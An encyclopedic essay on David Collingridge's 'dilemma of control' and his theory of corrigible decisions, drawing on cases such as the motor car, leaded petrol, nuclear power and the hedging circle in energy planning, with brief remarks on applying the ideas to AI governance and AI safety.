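# The Collingridge dilemma and its use in AI safety and governance

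## The dilemma and the book it comes from

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem about when to control a technology. While a technology is young, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but by the time the harms are plain, control is slow and costly. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the "dilemma of control". The book belongs to the academic field of science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

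Writers on artificial intelligence now often cite the dilemma in two overlapping areas, AI governance and AI safety. AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and institutions through which people steer the development and use of AI. AI safety is research and engineering to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment research, the attempt to build systems that pursue what their designers intend.

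### Collingridge and his question

Wellcome Collection's *David Collingridge*, a library catalogue page, gives Collingridge's dates as 1945 to 2005 and describes him as a technologist. USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology* calls him a "chemist and philosopher", and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, calls him a historian of science. The confusion is understandable, because the Technology Policy Unit at Aston University in Birmingham, where he worked, seems to have drawn in people with a scientific training who wanted to study the politics of science. Its founder, Ernest Braun, became professor of physics at Aston in 1967 and turned to technology policy in 1973, according to ITA's *Ernest Braun 1925-2015* (2015), an obituary from the Austrian institute that grew out of his later work. Stewart Russell,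 a physical scientist from Cambridge, came to the unit in 1977 to retrain in social science, according to an obituary in Times Higher Education.

Braun went on to technology assessment, the practice of studying a technology's likely effects on society to advise the people who decide about it. The practice was then quite new. The US Congress set up the first institution for it, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972, after a decade in which pesticides and other technologies had worried politicians and the public (*Assessing Technological Innovations*, 2022). Such an office is most useful if its analysts can find out about harms while there is still time to act on them, but Collingridge doubted that they could. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, count his dilemma among the best-established challenges to technology assessment.

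*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), the fullest critical review of Collingridge's work, dates his active research from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. His first book with Braun appeared in 1977, and a paper on the entrenchment of technology followed in 1979. After *The Social Control of Technology* came *Critical Decision Making* (1982), a book on the control of nuclear power (1983), *Science Speaks to Power* (1986, with Colin Reeve), on experts in policymaking, and *The Management of Scale* (1992), on major mistakes by large organisations. The dilemma thus came early in his work, which continued for another twelve years and mostly concerned how people should make decisions when they are likely to be wrong.

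The preface to the 200-page book, published in 1980, asks whether we can control our technology, which Collingridge ranked among the "most pressing problems of our time". Genus and Stirling read him as asking how far people usually left out of decisions about a technology could shape its direction, against the interests of those already in charge of it. "Social control of technology" therefore means control by society, and a technology may be out of control in this sense even if its owners run it with perfect precision.

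### The dilemma as an argument

Collingridge began from two conditions that people must meet to avoid a technology's harms. They must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid those effects.

The dilemma is that people seldom know enough about a technology's harms while it is still easy to control. Collingridge wrote on page 19 of the book that in a technology's early stages, when people can still control it, they cannot know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

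Collingridge never put this into the strict form that logicians call a dilemma, in which every available option leads to a bad result. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him. One of Croy's two versions runs, in slightly altered words:

1. Anyone who tries to control a technology either predicts its consequences early or reacts to the consequences as they unfold.
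2. If they predict early, the attempt fails, because the predictions are unreliable.
3. If they react to consequences, the attempt fails, because the developed technology is rigid.
4. Therefore the attempt fails, through unreliable prediction or through rigidity.

The claim about unreliable predictions is called the prediction horn, and the claim about rigidity is called the control horn. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

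It is also stronger than what Collingridge wrote. He wrote that controlling a technology is difficult, and "not rarely impossible", which leaves room for cases where control succeeds. He claimed that people know too little early on to warrant control, which is weaker than claiming that they know nothing. How much knowledge is enough will depend on what control would cost and who has to be persuaded. He described late control as "costly and slow". Later restatements tend to drop these qualifications. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, says that change becomes "exceedingly costly or even impossible" once a technology is deeply entrenched, that is, once other technologies, firms and habits have adjusted to it. This may well be true of some technologies, but it is a bolder claim than Collingridge's on page 19.

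Another way to write the argument keeps the two conditions in view. Let *K* be the date by which people know enough about a harm to justify acting on it, and let *L* be the date after which acting has become slow and expensive. Control that is both justified and cheap is possible only between *K* and *L*, which means that it is possible only if *K* comes before *L*. The dilemma then amounts to the claim that, for many technologies and for the harms that matter, *K* comes after *L*. (Both dates stand in for gradual changes. Liebert and Schmidt complain, fairly, that Collingridge was not very specific about what he meant by "early" and "late".)

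Put like this, the dilemma is a claim that a technology becomes hard to change before its harms are known, but the order can differ from case to case. USC Dornsife's piece on van der Vleuten, a historian of technology, describes early refrigerators whose doors closed with a latch. Children playing hide-and-seek climbed into abandoned ones and suffocated. Engineers had not foreseen this, so the prediction horn applies in full. After a media outcry, they replaced the latch with a door that opens with a push. Although the danger was discovered late, the design could still be changed, because making new refrigerators safer didn't require rebuilding kitchens or the electricity supply.

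Liebert and Schmidt find that the argument rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. The first is that a technology passes through its stages in order. The second is that the knowledge that counts is factual knowledge of future effects. The third is that the people who control a technology act on it from outside, as legislators do. None of these is obviously wrong for the technologies Collingridge studied, but the argument needs all three, and they are easy to overlook in a one-sentence summary.

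### The motor car in 1908

Collingridge illustrates the dilemma with the car. In Croy's retelling, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have predicted the effects on society. These included air pollution, lead in petrol, the depletion of a non-renewable fuel and changes in how people live. By the time Collingridge was writing, these effects were well known, but the car had become very hard to change.

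Hansard (1908), the official record of parliamentary debates, allows a rough check on the 1908 half of the example. Members of Parliament were already complaining about cars, and some wanted to control their design. On 13 July, Harold Cox asked the government to consider requiring every motor vehicle to carry a sealed device that would shut off the engine and apply the brake at the legal speed limit. A week later, Hansard records one question about refusing to register cars capable of more than twenty miles an hour, and another from Cox about banning from public roads any vehicle able to exceed fifteen on level ground. In the House of Lords, the main complaint was dust. On 29 July, a speaker described how it affected people in roadside cottages, especially on Sunday afternoons, "their only holiday". He said a Royal Commission had named three ways to reduce the dust, starting with changes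 to the structure of the car.

These exchanges support Collingridge on prediction, though in a slightly different way from the one his example suggests. The members of 1908 knew about dust, damaged roads and speeding, and had a Royal Commission's findings to cite, but these were not the harms on Collingridge's list. A limit of fifteen miles an hour, built into every car, might have changed the later history of motoring, but nobody in these exchanges proposed it for that reason, and nobody could have defended it by pointing to suburbs or leaded petrol.

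The record gives Collingridge less support on ease of change. John Burns, the minister who answered Cox about the sealed device, said that the Royal Commission had already looked into mechanical limits on speed, and he cited engineering difficulties and expense. So even in 1908, control was difficult and expensive enough to make people hesitate. The example still works if "easy" means easier than in 1980, when changing the car also meant changing the refineries, road networks and towns that had grown up around it, but not if it means without difficulty or expense. The distinction matters because anyone who proposes early control of a technology will face a similar objection and will have little evidence of harm with which to answer it.

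### Where Collingridge went from there

The book opens with the dilemma as a problem, though many people who know the dilemma take it to be the book's conclusion. The two ways out are to bring *K* forward by learning about harms sooner and to push *L* back by keeping the technology changeable for longer. Collingridge thought most attempts to resolve the dilemma had sought earlier knowledge, and he considered those attempts hopeless.

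His reason was partly that a technology's social effects depend on how it develops, which in turn depends, he wrote, on "a whole bundle of unknown factors". The car's effect on air quality, for example, depended on how many people bought cars, what fuel the cars burned and how far people drove. Nobody could have worked these out by examining a car in 1908.

The other part of his reason concerns decision theory. In the standard Bayesian method for choosing under uncertainty, the decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the option with the highest sum of probability times value. This works for a decision under risk, such as a bet on dice, where the list is complete. Collingridge held that choices about new technologies are decisions under ignorance, in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give them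 probabilities. If lead poisoning from exhaust fumes is missing from the list, refining the probabilities of the other outcomes will not add it. He based this on a view he took from the philosopher Karl Popper, that people cannot show in advance that a decision is right and do better to look for errors in the decisions they have made.

Collingridge reasoned that if mistakes are certain and foresight is poor, the problem to work on is how hard mistakes are to correct, so he focused on the control horn of the dilemma. The rest of his theory is about what makes established technologies inflexible and how people can choose options that remain open to correction, which he called corrigible decisions. Liebert and Schmidt therefore describe him as a critic of his own dilemma. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* also notes that he did not think the dilemma insurmountable.

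The dilemma alone doesn't settle whether governments should act early, before the chance is gone, or wait, since early action would be guesswork. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), which applies the dilemma to speculative technologies including AI systems for scoring citizens, mentions a third option, which is to keep regulation agile so that it can follow what people learn. Collingridge's thinking was similar, but he wanted the technology itself to stay changeable. Being able to rewrite a rule in a week helps a regulator little if the industry needs twenty years to comply.

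### From technology studies to AI

By the 2010s, the dilemma had already become a common reference in responsible innovation, a research-policy programme that asks innovators to anticipate effects, reflect on their purposes, include the public and respond to what they learn. Genus and Stirling reviewed that literature and found that many papers cited the dilemma but engaged much less with the arguments around it. The papers left out much of what Collingridge said about the dogmatism of experts, the effects of competition and the drawbacks of large scale, even though the field was close to his own and shared many of its concerns.

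AI is a more distant case, and the argument for taking Collingridge's whole theory seriously is at least as strong there. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because firms and governments keep deploying it in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, where people may recognise the harm only after it has happened. If that is right, Collingridge's work on acting before the evidence is available and keeping decisions reversible should be more useful to people working on AI than the two-line summary of the dilemma.

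Collingridge and alignment researchers also happen to share the word "corrigible". Alignment researchers use it for an AI system that does not resist being corrected, retrained or shut down. Collingridge used it for decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. The two ideas are related, but a decision about a corrigible AI system can itself be incorrigible. For instance, a company could build the system into so many services that switching it off would do more damage than leaving it on.

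Collingridge's theory may not fit AI. The cases in his 1980 and 1992 books included system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. All are big, expensive and take years to build, and his account of why technologies are hard to change relies heavily on this. An AI company can alter a model that runs on its own servers in an afternoon, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, once copies are in circulation. None of Collingridge's cases closely matches either situation.

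## Why established technologies are hard to change

Collingridge argued that an established technology is hard to change mainly because of entrenchment, competition, the "hedging circle", long lead times, large scale and the dogmatism of experts. Entrenchment, long lead times and large scale make change expensive, so they bring forward *L*, the date after which control is slow and costly. Competition and the hedging circle leave few alternatives to change to. Dogmatic experts delay *K*, the date by which people know enough to justify acting. A society can therefore keep a harmful technology that would be quite cheap to replace, because the people who could replace it don't know that they should.

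### Entrenchment

A technology starts to become entrenched when people make sensible adjustments to it. A family moves to a suburb that only a car can reach, a mechanic trains on one kind of engine, and a refinery buys equipment for one kind of fuel. Each now depends on the technology staying roughly as it is. Changing it requires paying for a replacement and for redoing these adjustments. The cost of redoing them keeps growing even if the technology stays the same. It is also hard to see, because thousands of households and firms would each pay a small part of it.

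*Momentum*, an essay on a closely related idea in technology studies, describes how Americans built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport after they adopted the car. Going back is impractical because the dense cities that buses and trolleys used to serve no longer exist. A city council could easily buy buses, but the houses would still be too far apart for the old system to work.

Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare an entrenched technology to a train on a track. The comparison is a little too strong, since Collingridge claimed that change becomes expensive and slow, whereas a train cannot leave its track at all. But it does capture how an entrenched technology can keep improving. Cars became safer and more efficient throughout the twentieth century while remaining cars. Genus and Stirling add that entrenchment is a problem of power as well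 as information, since people may know exactly what is wrong with a technology and still lack the means to change it.

### Competition

Collingridge lists competition among the reasons established technologies are hard to change. He thought rivals often stop trying different things once they share a picture of the future with a particular technology at its centre. Firms, countries or trading blocs then compete to build that technology better or sooner. A firm that pauses to explore something else loses ground to those that don't, and a government that hesitates fears that its neighbours will get ahead.

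According to Genus and Stirling, competition over the same technology reduces the number of options and dulls the critical ability of the people with most influence. This makes the technology harder to control later, because when the harm becomes clear, nobody has developed an alternative far enough to use, even though several may have looked promising at the start. Competition has this effect only if the competitors agree about what they are competing over. Where newcomers can profit from a different technology, competition may make the old one easier to replace, as it did in the British electricity industry around 1990.

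### The hedging circle

The hedging circle, from the fifth chapter of *The Social Control of Technology*, explains how planners can expand a technology for years without discovering that they have made a mistake. Collingridge's example was energy. The circle has four steps:

1. Planners have to decide now how many power stations the country will need in the future. They consider a shortage much worse than a surplus, so they adopt a generous forecast of demand, just in case.
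2. The forecast justifies a large increase in supply. The existing system of big central power stations looks like the safest way to provide it, so the planners order more of them.
3. The new stations make electricity plentiful and cheap, and consumers adjust by finding more uses for it.
4. Demand rises to somewhere near the forecast. The planners conclude that they were right to be generous, and they make the next forecast in the same way.

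The first step is reasonable if the planner's decision doesn't affect future demand. Suppose that a unit of shortage costs nine times as much as a unit of surplus. To minimize expected cost, a planner should then build enough to meet demand in nine cases out of ten, which will usually be too much. In the hedging circle, however, the decision helps to create the demand, so almost any forecast would have seemed correct.

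Genus and Stirling explain that the planners also think of error as a failure to meet the demand for electricity that they forecast. By that standard, another large power station looks cautious, while energy efficiency or small local generators look risky. The planners give little weight to the consequences of being stuck with the wrong kind of power station. Collingridge returned to this problem in a 1983 book, which attacks the argument that countries should develop nuclear power to guard against future energy shortages.

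More recent American forecasts support only part of this account. Rocky Mountain Institute, an energy research organisation, found that for at least a decade planners had on average over-forecast electricity demand by one percentage point for each year of the forecast. A ten-year forecast was therefore more than 10 percent too high. This fits the first step well but not the fourth, because demand did not rise to match the forecasts. One reason the institute gives is a permanent fall in the amount of energy the US economy needs. Another may be that customers had to pay for unneeded power stations, so extra supply did not necessarily make electricity cheaper.

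The full circle probably requires an economy where people readily find new uses for cheap power. Even where the circle exists, planners can sometimes break it. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth* describes how PJM, the largest US grid operator, lowered its demand forecast just weeks after expectations of a boom had produced record auction prices. New data centres are a large source of uncertainty in that forecast.

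### Four signs of an inflexible technology

Some technologies are inflexible before anyone has had time to adjust to them. Collingridge looked for four signs of this:

- **Long lead time.** Years pass between the decision to build and the first day of operation, and the builder learns little about performance until then. If a plant takes ten years to build and a utility orders one every year, it will have ordered ten before it has any experience of running the first.
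- **Large unit size.** A few big units give engineers fewer chances to learn than many small ones, and each mistake is bigger. They also make it hard to expand or shrink the system gradually.
- **Capital intensity.** The owner spends most of the money before the plant produces anything. If the plant turns out to be a mistake, closing it recovers very little, so the owner has a reason to keep running it.
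- **Dependence on special infrastructure.** The technology needs other facilities that have few uses apart from it. These have to come first, or at the same time, and they lose most of their value if the technology fails.

The same features often make a technology cheaper when all goes well. A large power station, for example, may produce electricity at a lower cost per unit than several small ones. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge as arguing that these economies of scale come with severe diseconomies if the decision was wrong, because society then responds slowly and the remedy is expensive. A cost comparison that assumes the decision is right will leave out these diseconomies.

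#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power shows all four signs. Its plants are large, expensive and take many years to build, and they depend on complicated infrastructure, including uranium enrichment plants. In *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983), Collingridge used nuclear power to test two theories about how governments make policy. One was "synoptic rationality", in which decision-makers gather full information about every option and choose the best. He rejected this theory because nobody can obtain all that information.

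The other theory came from the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought policy works best when many groups press their own interests and adjust to one another, so that policy changes in small steps and people soon notice mistakes. Collingridge was much more sympathetic to this theory, but he found that it also failed for nuclear power. A country cannot adopt the nuclear fuel cycle in small steps, since even the first commercial reactor requires fuel, specialists and somewhere to put the waste. He examined the history of nuclear power in Britain, the United States and France, and found that errors had been costly and hard to correct. He judged the breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more fuel than it uses, to be even less flexible.

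Collingridge concluded that technologies this inflexible are not worth developing, and that governments should end research on the breeder reactor. This is a drastic conclusion, and his reasoning for it is open to question. Lindblom's theory failed on an important case, and Collingridge defended it by recommending that governments avoid such cases. Someone who thinks a country needs nuclear power could just as well conclude that the country needs a better way of making decisions.

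Britain's choice of reactor is a good example of the kind of error Collingridge had in mind. In the 1960s, the government chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design, over the American pressurised water reactor. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* recalls that the economist David Henderson later called this one of the biggest policy errors any UK government had made. But an error over one design doesn't show that the whole technology was a mistake. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* argues that the French showed the technology's flaws could be overcome, and that an important reason it failed in America was that its promoters pushed it too quickly. The first commercial American plant, begun in 1954, used a type of reactor that Westinghouse was building for submarines. Such haste is especially damaging when lead times are long, so the American experience supports Collingridge's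 account of how mistakes accumulate, but the French experience makes it harder to accept that the plants should never have been built.

A reviewer of the 1983 book raised a more basic objection in 1984. Collingridge wrote as though governments would avoid inflexible technologies once somebody pointed out the problem. But the features that made nuclear power inflexible were part of its appeal. Large, expensive plants suited states that wanted central control over energy, and the need for expertise meant steady work for nuclear scientists and administrators. If so, telling them that nuclear power was inflexible would not have put them off. The four signs can still describe what makes mistakes costly, but the objection suggests that a government may see them and go ahead anyway.

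#### Tower blocks, irrigation and the space shuttle

In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge applied the four signs to other large projects, including system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. System building meant making a building's parts in a factory and assembling them on site. *Consensus and compromise* (2021), a doctoral thesis on Britain's post-war high-rise housing, describes the hope that this would make construction faster and cheaper. The saving came from repeating standard parts, so a fault in one would appear in every block that used it. A large irrigation scheme delivers little water until engineers have finished the dam and main canals, so farmers cannot try it on a few fields first.

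The space shuttle is a more complicated example. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, calls it an extreme example of exaggerated performance claims and underestimated costs. Part of the trouble was that one vehicle had to satisfy several powerful customers. According to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, the US Air Force essentially dictated how far the shuttle could fly to either side of its path during descent (its cross-range capability) and wanted room for large payloads. The White House budget office pressed NASA to hold down the total cost.

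According to NASA's account, more spending on early research and development might also have made each flight cheaper. A low initial cost is therefore not a sure sign of flexibility, since a government that saves money on development may commit itself to a vehicle that is expensive for as long as it flies.

The four signs can also apply to software. Collingridge and Margetts used them to examine the computerisation of the UK social security system, and argued that large government computing projects can meet the criteria for an inflexible technology. A computer system that pays benefits across a whole country may be much harder to change than program code appears to be.

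### Experts and the case of leaded petrol

Collingridge used "dogmatism" to mean the ways people with a stake in an entrenched technology avoid criticism of it. He thought experts played a central part. In Genus and Stirling's summary of the 1992 book, experts tend to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the needs of the large organisations and governments that commission their work. Experts can be biased in these ways without lying, since an engineer who has spent twenty years on one kind of reactor will naturally know more about its promise than about the alternatives.

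Institutions can make this worse in three ways, according to the same account. Some interests can pay for far more expertise than others, official secrecy can protect important claims from scrutiny, and a few experts can dominate a field. Collingridge's example of domination was Robert Kehoe, an American physician whose findings set the accepted but incorrect limit for safe exposure to lead.

In the early 1920s, General Motors was second to Ford in sales and wanted to compete by selling a more powerful Cadillac, but the engine "knocked" because the fuel ignited too early. In 1921, its chemists discovered that tetraethyl lead prevented this. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, write that an equally effective alcohol additive was available, which experts considered cleaner, but that alternatives such as ethanol were likely to be much less profitable. Kovarik (1994),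 in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, likewise argues that the industry passed over viable alternatives.

In 1922, the year before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from it would collect in busy streets and seriously threaten public health. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about this, the company replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, although it had no experimental data. By 1925, about a dozen workers at the plants making the additive had died, some after violent hallucinations. The makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925.

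One of the speakers was Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. Needleman and Gee quote his prediction that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Henderson came close to stating the Collingridge dilemma 55 years before Collingridge's book. His prediction also shows that the harm was foreseeable in outline, though in 1925 the critics lacked evidence strong enough to justify a ban.

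Kehoe, whom General Motors had hired the year before, made that lack of evidence decisive. According to Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Kehoe said the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show that it was an actual danger to the public. But he argued that a material this valuable should not be discarded "on the basis of opinion". Whether this offer was reasonable depended on who was going to produce the evidence.

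An expert committee reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol. It also warned that widespread use might create dangers it had not been able to study, and asked for the investigation to continue. The Public Health Service refused to pay for further investigation and followed Kehoe's advice to leave the research to the industry. The lead industry built and equipped a laboratory for him, paid nearly all his salary and financed most of his research. He later described the laboratory as the only source of new information on health standards for lead.

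He estimated from experiments in exposure chambers that air containing about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre was safe. In 1966 he also told a Senate subcommittee that doctors had not seen lead poisoning begin in infants and young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. According to Needleman and Gee, researchers now associate lead with damage to the nervous system at 5 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood and even lower, and no level appears to be harmless to a child's developing brain.

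Kehoe was wrong partly because of his method. He treated a certain amount of lead in the body as normal because people generally had it and seemed to excrete as much as they took in. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson pointed out that what is typical in a polluted country need not be natural or safe. As Nriagu recounts, Patterson estimated that air before industry had contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, while city air in the 1960s contained more than 1 microgram. The city level was about a hundredth of what Kehoe's standard allowed, but about two thousand times Patterson's estimate of the natural level. Patterson also argued that recognised lead poisoning was only the extreme end of a range of effects, many of which doctors could not easily detect.

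These histories largely confirm Collingridge's example, though they change its emphasis. Genus and Stirling describe Kehoe as the leading authority of the 1930s, but his influence began in 1925 and lasted into the 1960s. It also owed a great deal to money. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, writes that as leaded petrol became more profitable, scientists willing to support the industry received funding to act as guardians of the health criteria for lead. A less dogmatic man in Kehoe's post might have reached different conclusions, but he might also have lost the post. (The historians are not neutral here. Needleman was himself a prominent researcher on lead's effects on children, and Nriagu plainly admires Patterson. But much of their case rests on the public record of the 1925 conference and the 1966 hearings.)

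Judging roughly by the dates, the control of knowledge seems to have delayed the removal of lead from petrol in the United States more than the difficulty of changing the fuel did. Forty years passed between Henderson's warning and Patterson's paper, and in that time American use of lead in petrol grew to well over 100,000 tons a year. The phase-out began in the 1970s, within about fifteen years of the paper. Entrenchment did slow it, since parts of Europe did not finish until around 2005.

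### Lock-in, and who gains from it

Economists usually discuss entrenchment as "lock-in", the subject of a paper the economist Brian Arthur published in 1989, nine years after Collingridge's book. In lock-in, a technology gains a lead over its rivals and keeps it because each new user makes it more attractive to the next. Economists call this effect increasing returns to adoption.

A simplified version of Arthur's model shows how it works. Suppose half of all buyers prefer technology A by ten points and the other half prefer technology B by ten points. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each earlier sale of a technology adds one point to its value for everyone. At first, buyers choose the one they like. But if enough buyers who prefer A happen to arrive early, A will lead by more than ten sales, and from then on everyone will choose A, including people who prefer B. A may win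 even if B would have become the better technology with the same number of users.

Both Arthur and Collingridge thus explain how a society can end up with a technology that it would not choose again, and both emphasise that early choices matter more than they seem to at the time. But Arthur asked how one technology beats another, while Collingridge asked why people cannot change the winning technology after they discover that it does harm. Arthur's basic model also assumes that no firm is promoting either technology, so buyers lock themselves in without anyone planning the outcome or working to maintain it.

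Collingridge also points to people and organisations that help keep a technology in place. They include experts whose careers depend on it, large organisations that choose which experts to employ, and planners whose idea of caution favours whatever they already have. Increasing returns may help explain why motorists kept buying leaded petrol, but not why the industry funded almost all the research on its safety.

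A case in which lock-in ended suggests that this addition matters. For most of the twentieth century, power stations used steam turbines. *Constructing Success in the Electric Power Industry* (Watson, 2001) traces how the combined cycle gas turbine, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to drive another, became the industry's preferred technology. After blackouts in the 1960s, utilities bought gas turbines as emergency generators because they started quickly. Manufacturers used the revenue to improve their designs, which attracted more buyers, much as Arthur's theory would predict.

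The new plants were also flexible by most of Collingridge's signs. Builders could finish one in under two years, compared with four to ten years for other large plants, and could put several medium-sized units side by side. Capacity cost about £300 per kilowatt, compared with £650 for a plant using one of the newer, cleaner methods of burning coal. However, the new plants still depended on a supply of gas, which limited their flexibility.

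But a cheaper and more flexible technology was not enough. Britain's rapid switch to gas around 1990 followed the privatisation of the electricity industry, which let in new companies that wanted plants they could build quickly with borrowed money. A minister set aside British and European legal restrictions on burning gas in power stations. Watson argues that the Conservative government also saw gas as a convenient way to weaken the coal miners' union. The largest equipment manufacturers had little reason to resist, because they were already experts in turbines and stood to gain at the expense of boiler makers. Part of the old technology also survived, since a steam turbine produces about a third of a combined cycle plant's power.

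## Collingridge's remedy of choosing what can be corrected

Collingridge's remedy for the dilemma is to prefer corrigible decisions. A government that follows it will sometimes pay more for a power station, or accept a less efficient one, because it expects to be wrong about something and wants to be able to correct the mistake. But if nobody can foresee what will go wrong, it is hard to see how anyone can judge what that ability is worth.

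### Why better forecasts would not be enough

Collingridge's doubts about forecasting depend on the difference between risk, where people can list the possible outcomes and estimate their probabilities, and ignorance, where the list is incomplete. In between are decisions where people can list the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. An article from SGR, a British organisation of scientists and engineers, gives the introduction of CFCs as an example of ignorance. Manufacturers adopted these gases for refrigerators because they were neither flammable nor toxic. An analyst at the time might have estimated the chances of fire and poisoning quite accurately, and those estimates would have favoured CFCs, but nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer as a possible outcome.

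A defender of Bayesian methods can reply that the analyst should add an entry for "something nobody has thought of". This is sensible as a reminder to leave a margin, but the entry needs a cost as well as a probability. If the analyst gives it a probability of 5 percent, it adds £5 million to the option's expected cost if the harm would cost £100 million, and £5 billion if the harm would cost £100 billion. Nobody has identified the harm, so there is little evidence for either figure, and the analyst's guess may settle the comparison between options.

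Later policy writers have often shared these doubts. *Control in Crisis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a tradition called "decision-making under deep uncertainty", whose practitioners assume from the start that their ignorance will persist. Marchant and Stevens's *Resilience* proposes planning for resilience with emerging technologies, largely because regulators find realistic risks so hard to predict.

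### Popper and the attempt to justify decisions

Collingridge drew a second objection from Popper. He opposed the view that a decision is rational only if the people making it can justify it, which he called "justificationist". His alternative was fallibilism. Popper argued that no number of observations can prove a scientific law, but a single observation can refute one, so scientists should make bold claims and try hard to refute them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fallibilism is a claim about people's powers of thought, not about truth. A belief may be true even though the person who holds it cannot rule out being wrong.

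Collingridge applied this to values in his thesis at Aston, *The fallibilist theory of value and its application to decision making* (1979). Suppose a minister says cheap electricity matters because it relieves poverty. Someone can ask why relieving poverty matters, and the minister needs another value to support that one. The questions would end only at a value that needed no support, and Collingridge argued that no such value exists. He also argued that all but very weak sets of values have factual consequences, so facts that count against them may always turn up.

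Collingridge concluded that people should test their values against facts, much as scientists test theories. On this view, a decision is rational if the people making it have exposed it to criticism, whether or not it is the best one available. Since any decision may prove wrong, it is worth giving something up for one that is easy to reverse. He reached this preference for reversible decisions through a general theory of value, a year before he published the book on technology.

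David Sanford Horner, who writes on computer ethics, uses the same reasoning to argue against justifying large systems, such as national air traffic control or health records, by adding up their expected benefits and harms. He points out that we can have full information only about the past.

The argument from fallibility seems weaker than the argument from ignorance. A Bayesian can agree that no decision is beyond doubt. For example, an engineer who gives a bridge a 99.9 percent chance of standing for a century does not claim certainty. Being fallible means that we can make mistakes, but not that our mistakes are common or serious. Collingridge's case against Bayesian methods therefore depends mostly on the possibility of outcomes that nobody has listed.

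### Small steps and Lindblom

Collingridge took from Popper a reason to expect mistakes and from Charles Lindblom a way for governments to work with them. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator responsible for inflation policy, who might try to list all the relevant values in order of importance, including full employment and the protection of small savings, and then rate every possible policy by how well it achieved them. Lindblom thought this possible only for very simple problems. For complex ones, most administrators make "successive limited comparisons". They look at a few policies close to the current one, try one, and adjust it when they see what happens. A Bayesian calculation would need their goals to be settled beforehand, but the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* notes that they work out what they want while they compare policies.

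Collingridge adopted both Lindblom's small steps and his mutual adjustment between groups. Genus and Stirling explain that mutual adjustment helps to prevent some of the worst mistakes of central planning. By 1992, Collingridge was writing that learning by trial and error requires groups with different interests to share power, "each having a veto".

Collingridge turned this into a rule for choosing technologies, that people should avoid decisions they cannot make incrementally. Lindblom's administrator can raise a tax slightly this year and lower it again next year, but engineers cannot build a tenth of a dam to see whether it works. Collingridge therefore used his signs of inflexibility, such as long lead times and large units, to tell which technologies allow small steps.

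The veto lets people who would suffer from a new technology stop it, but it also lets people who profit from an established technology block its replacement. Genus and Stirling raise a related difficulty about climate change, where governments may need to make broad changes urgently. They suggest that small steps can sometimes add up to a transformation, but accept that the tension remains.

Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning has lasted better than the strategy he recommended. *Incrementalism* (2015), a review of his ideas, finds that the criticism "has stood the test of time well", but calls his 1959 paper a spent intellectual force because scholars now seldom discuss incrementalism as a coherent strategy. The review also quotes a 1993 essay by Woodhouse and Collingridge, who were sympathetic to incrementalism but conceded that it had not produced a lively research tradition.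 Collingridge's remedy draws on a strong argument against planning everything in advance and a less developed account of what to do instead.

### What makes a decision corrigible

Collingridge called a decision corrigible when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage soon and at little expense. Corrigibility depends on four quantities. The monitoring cost is what people spend on looking for mistakes. The error cost is the loss they suffer while the mistake stands. The correction time is how long the remedy takes to work after they find the mistake, and the control cost is what they spend on applying it.

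To see how these fit together, imagine a city that switches its buses to a new fuel, which turns out to damage the engines. The figures are invented, and so is the simple formula, which is not Collingridge's:

total loss = monitoring cost + (error cost per month × months until the remedy works) + control cost

Suppose the damage costs £2 million a month, the city takes 18 months to notice it, and refitting the buses takes another 6 months and costs £10 million. The error cost is £48 million, and the total loss is £58 million. If the city had spent £6 million on inspecting engines and noticed the damage after 3 months, the error cost would have been £18 million and the total loss, including the inspections, £34 million, a saving of £24 million. But if the fuel had been harmless, the city would have spent the £6 million without avoiding any loss.

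Collingridge also valued insensitivity to error. Genus and Stirling explain that a technology has this property when people can discover and remedy a mistaken decision quickly, and when the mistake makes "little difference to the final pay-off" compared with the correct option. A household's choice of light bulb is insensitive to error in this sense, unlike a country's choice of reactor. Where nobody knows the control cost in advance, Collingridge preferred options with low fixed costs, since their owners lose less if they have to abandon them.

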